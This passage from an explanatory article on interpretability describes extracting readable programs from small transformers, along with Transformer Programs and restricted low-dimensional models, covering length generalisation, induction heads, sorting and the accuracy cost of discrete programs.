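| 4 | separator | position 3 | position 1, which comes after the start marker | 7 |
| 5 | 7 | position 4 | position 2, which comes after a 7 | 2 |
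| 6 | 2 | position 5 | position 3, which comes after a 2 | 9 |
| 7 | 9 | position 6 | position 4, which comes after a 9 | end marker |

The first map is a diagonal shifted by one. In the rows for the copy, the second map is a diagonal shifted by three. This pattern was ambiguous in the earlier copying example, but the program removes the ambiguity because line 3 compares tokens and doesn't use `pos`.

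The separator has no earlier copy, so a special rule matches it with the start marker. At the final 9, the head finds the separator instead of a number, and the fixed score in line 6 makes the model stop. In the second map's rows for the original list, the current number has no match, so all the scores are equal and the weight spreads evenly. This has no effect on the answer.

This is the induction head again, but the method found it without anyone looking for one. The method also found programs with no routing. For strings made of a run of a's, then b's, and so on up to e's, the program needs no attention because one `project` line lists which letters may follow the current one.

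### Which models gave up a program

Huang and colleagues trained the models on inputs of up to 50 tokens, with random offsets so that training covered every position number up to 150. They then tested the models on inputs of up to 150 tokens and counted a model as generalising if it got at least 90% of the longest inputs right.

Models generalised on eight of the 11 algorithmic tasks, and extraction worked for all eight. It failed for the other three, which were copying strings with repeats, parity and binary addition. The addition model got only half of its sums right even at training lengths, so length wasn't its only problem. The other 17 tasks were formal languages, where the model must list every symbol that could come next. Models generalised on 14 of these, and extraction worked for nine of those 14. It failed for the three languages on which no model generalised.

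These counts mostly come from the best model for each task. A second experiment trained ten models with different seeds on each of the eight successful tasks:

| Task | Models that generalised | Models with an extracted program | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent symbol | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit in three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 | 2 |
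| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copying without repeated tokens | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Reversing without repeated tokens | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Copying without repeated pairs | 10 | 7 | 4 |

Extraction and generalisation still tend to go together, but at least three models yielded a program without generalising, and at least three generalised without yielding one. Encouragingly, the ten models for the most-frequent-symbol task all yielded the same program, even though they had seven different pruned circuits. A program doesn't record which head or layer does each step, so it can reveal an algorithm that models share even when their attention maps are arranged differently.

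### What a failure means

Huang and colleagues argue that models which don't generalise probably rely on heuristics that no short program could capture. They therefore treat most failures as findings about the models rather than faults in the method. In support of this, most of the models that failed still needed many connections when the researchers left their ordinary normalisation in place.

However, the test is harder for models that don't generalise, because their programs also have to reproduce their mistakes on long inputs. Those mistakes may be erratic even if the model's method on short inputs is simple. To check this, the researchers took six models that were nearly perfect up to 50 tokens and poor at the longest lengths, and repeated the extraction on short inputs only. It now worked for three of them, but for the other three, almost no predictions matched once the normalisation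 was linear.

Some failures look more like limits of the method. Models for nested brackets with maximum depths of 2, 4 and 12 all yielded programs based on counting. The model for depth 3 was right on every test input, but the method couldn't convert it to a program because its normalisation couldn't be made linear. It would be odd if only depth 3 needed a complicated algorithm, although models can solve the bracket task in many ways.

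Results from the copying model support the same conclusion. After 1,400 training steps, the model copied 99.2% of lists of 51 to 100 tokens and 81% of longer ones, but attempts to extract a program from it failed. Extraction from the finished model produced the seven-line program. Most of the copying mechanism was probably in place at the earlier checkpoint, with normalisation still affecting some answers.

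Earlier theoretical work helps explain one failure, on a language whose strings must all end in a 0 followed by any number of 2s. That work showed that C-RASP, a closely related dialect, can't express this language. In general, though, a failed extraction shows only that this method found no short program with linear normalisation.

Even a successfully extracted program may need further interpretation. In the published programs, named operations replaced only 34% of the `select` lines, 30% of the `project` lines and 19% of the MLPs. For the rest, a person has to interpret a table of numbers or a sample of inputs and outputs.

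The method also requires learned position vectors like GPT-2's, known as absolute position encodings. Huang and colleagues chose them because the theory of length generalisation is most developed for models that use them. Most current language models use RoPE, which adds no position vector to the residual stream, so translating them would require a different way to represent position. The researchers think a language model may contain short programs for particular tasks, though a whole model is unlikely to become one.

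### Building the program in

An alternative is to restrict the model before training so that it must be a program. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) keeps every variable in its own part of the residual stream, so heads add new variables without mixing the old ones. For each head, training selects one variable for the queries, one for the keys and one for the values, and learns a table that pairs each query value with exactly one key value.

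The head then puts all its weight on the nearest matching source, or on the start marker if there is no match. Its attention map therefore has a single 1 in each row, and the table converts directly into Python `if` statements. On a small recall task, one head's code makes position 5 attend to position 4, position 4 to position 3, and so on. This head and a second one together form an induction head. The program made no mistakes on the test set.

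Some heads count matches instead of copying from one source. They add 1 for every match, whereas a softmax head can only average.

We can't train a model directly on yes-or-no choices, because small changes to the weights wouldn't change the output. Training therefore starts with mixtures of the options and gradually sharpens them until each choice is nearly all or nothing. At the end, the model keeps only the most likely option for each choice.

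The programs got more than 99% of tokens right on five of seven algorithmic tasks. But standard transformers did better on most tasks, and the gap exceeded 50 percentage points in the hardest setting, with long inputs and a large vocabulary. Friedman and colleagues mostly attribute this to training, because they could write perfect programs by hand for many of the tasks the models failed to learn.

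### The cost in accuracy

The loss in accuracy is larger when we count whole answers instead of tokens. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained 240 Transformer Programs on each of nine tasks. The table shows selected results for the best models.

| Task | Tokens correct | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 100% | 100% |
| Matching two types of bracket | 99.35% | 95.75% |
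| Listing values by frequency | 82.89% | 16.45% |
| Adding numbers of up to two digits | 75.12% | 2.73% |

Much of the loss comes from sharpening the choices. At one point in a later addition run, the model with mixed choices got 90.5% of whole answers right, but the program extracted from it then got only 14.16% right. Better training data and a larger model raised the score for addition to 76.3%. The programs that Huang and colleagues extracted from ordinary models got 95% of answers right on average, though that figure covers only successful extractions and a different set of tasks.

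Readable code makes some errors easy to explain. One program that counted how often each number occurs in a list made no errors on the test sample, but it answered 6 when given seven 4s. The head had correctly counted seven, but the training data contained no example with that answer, so the output layer had no label for 7. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained five models, which then answered all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven values correctly.

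In another error, the routing was correct but the answer was wrong. Given the list 1 3 4 3 4 4 4, a program had to output the values from most to least frequent, which is 4 3 1, but it answered 4 4 1. A head had correctly counted four 4s. Without that count, the second output would have been 3 by a narrow margin, but the output layer's weights turned the count into a penalty of 8.6 for 3 and only 1.4 for 4, so the program output 4 instead.

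Lee and colleagues could explain this answer but not the whole program, which has more than 2,000 lines and 96 heads and MLPs. Although we can run and inspect every line, it is still hard to follow how the lines combine. The format guarantees that a program exists, but that program can be long.

### Two dimensions instead of discrete choices

Mahajne and Moldwin restricted the size of their model and kept the ordinary softmax. Readers get plots of its two-entry vectors instead of code.

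The token vectors form three groups: even numbers, odd numbers and the plus sign. The even numbers are spread out because the model has to distinguish them, while the odd numbers sit close together. The position vectors are arranged in steps over a smaller range, so a token's position shifts it slightly without moving it into another group. As a result, attention from the plus sign can give priority to even numbers, then to later positions.

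Mahajne and Moldwin write the retrieval described earlier as a six-step algorithm. The model makes almost no mistakes at plus signs, so the restriction barely reduces accuracy on this task. But they chose a task that fits in two dimensions, whereas the earlier bracket construction needs eight.

They also wrote the steps by hand and traced them through one sequence. The low error rate shows that the model follows the rule, but they didn't test the steps by intervening on the model, as pruning does.

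### Do ordinary models use the same algorithms?

A readable model shows that an algorithm can solve the task within the chosen restrictions, but not that an unrestricted model would learn it. A copying head in a Transformer Program has a sharp attention map because the design allows no other kind, so the sharpness isn't evidence about ordinary attention. Mahajne and Moldwin's model is better evidence on this point because its softmax could have spread the weight across positions.

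The two approaches sometimes agree, as with the induction head, which appeared both in a Transformer Program and in programs extracted from ordinary models. But they differ on sorting. Friedman and colleagues examined a sorting program of about 300 lines and found many heuristics. For example, one head attends to a 1 when the target position is near the start of the list and to a 4 when it is further along, which makes the program more likely to output those numbers at those positions.

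The program that Huang and colleagues extracted from an ordinary one-layer model is much closer to what a programmer would write. Its head attends to numbers larger than the current one and gives the most weight to the smallest of them, and the MLP picks the number with the most weight. After the largest number, the weight spreads over many sources, and the MLP uses this diffuse row as the signal to end the list.

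The two models had different tasks. The ordinary model wrote its list one number at a time and could compare each candidate with the last number written, whereas the Transformer Program had to fill every place at once. That may explain much of the difference, but it also makes the more readable Transformer Program an unreliable guide to how an ordinary transformer sorts.
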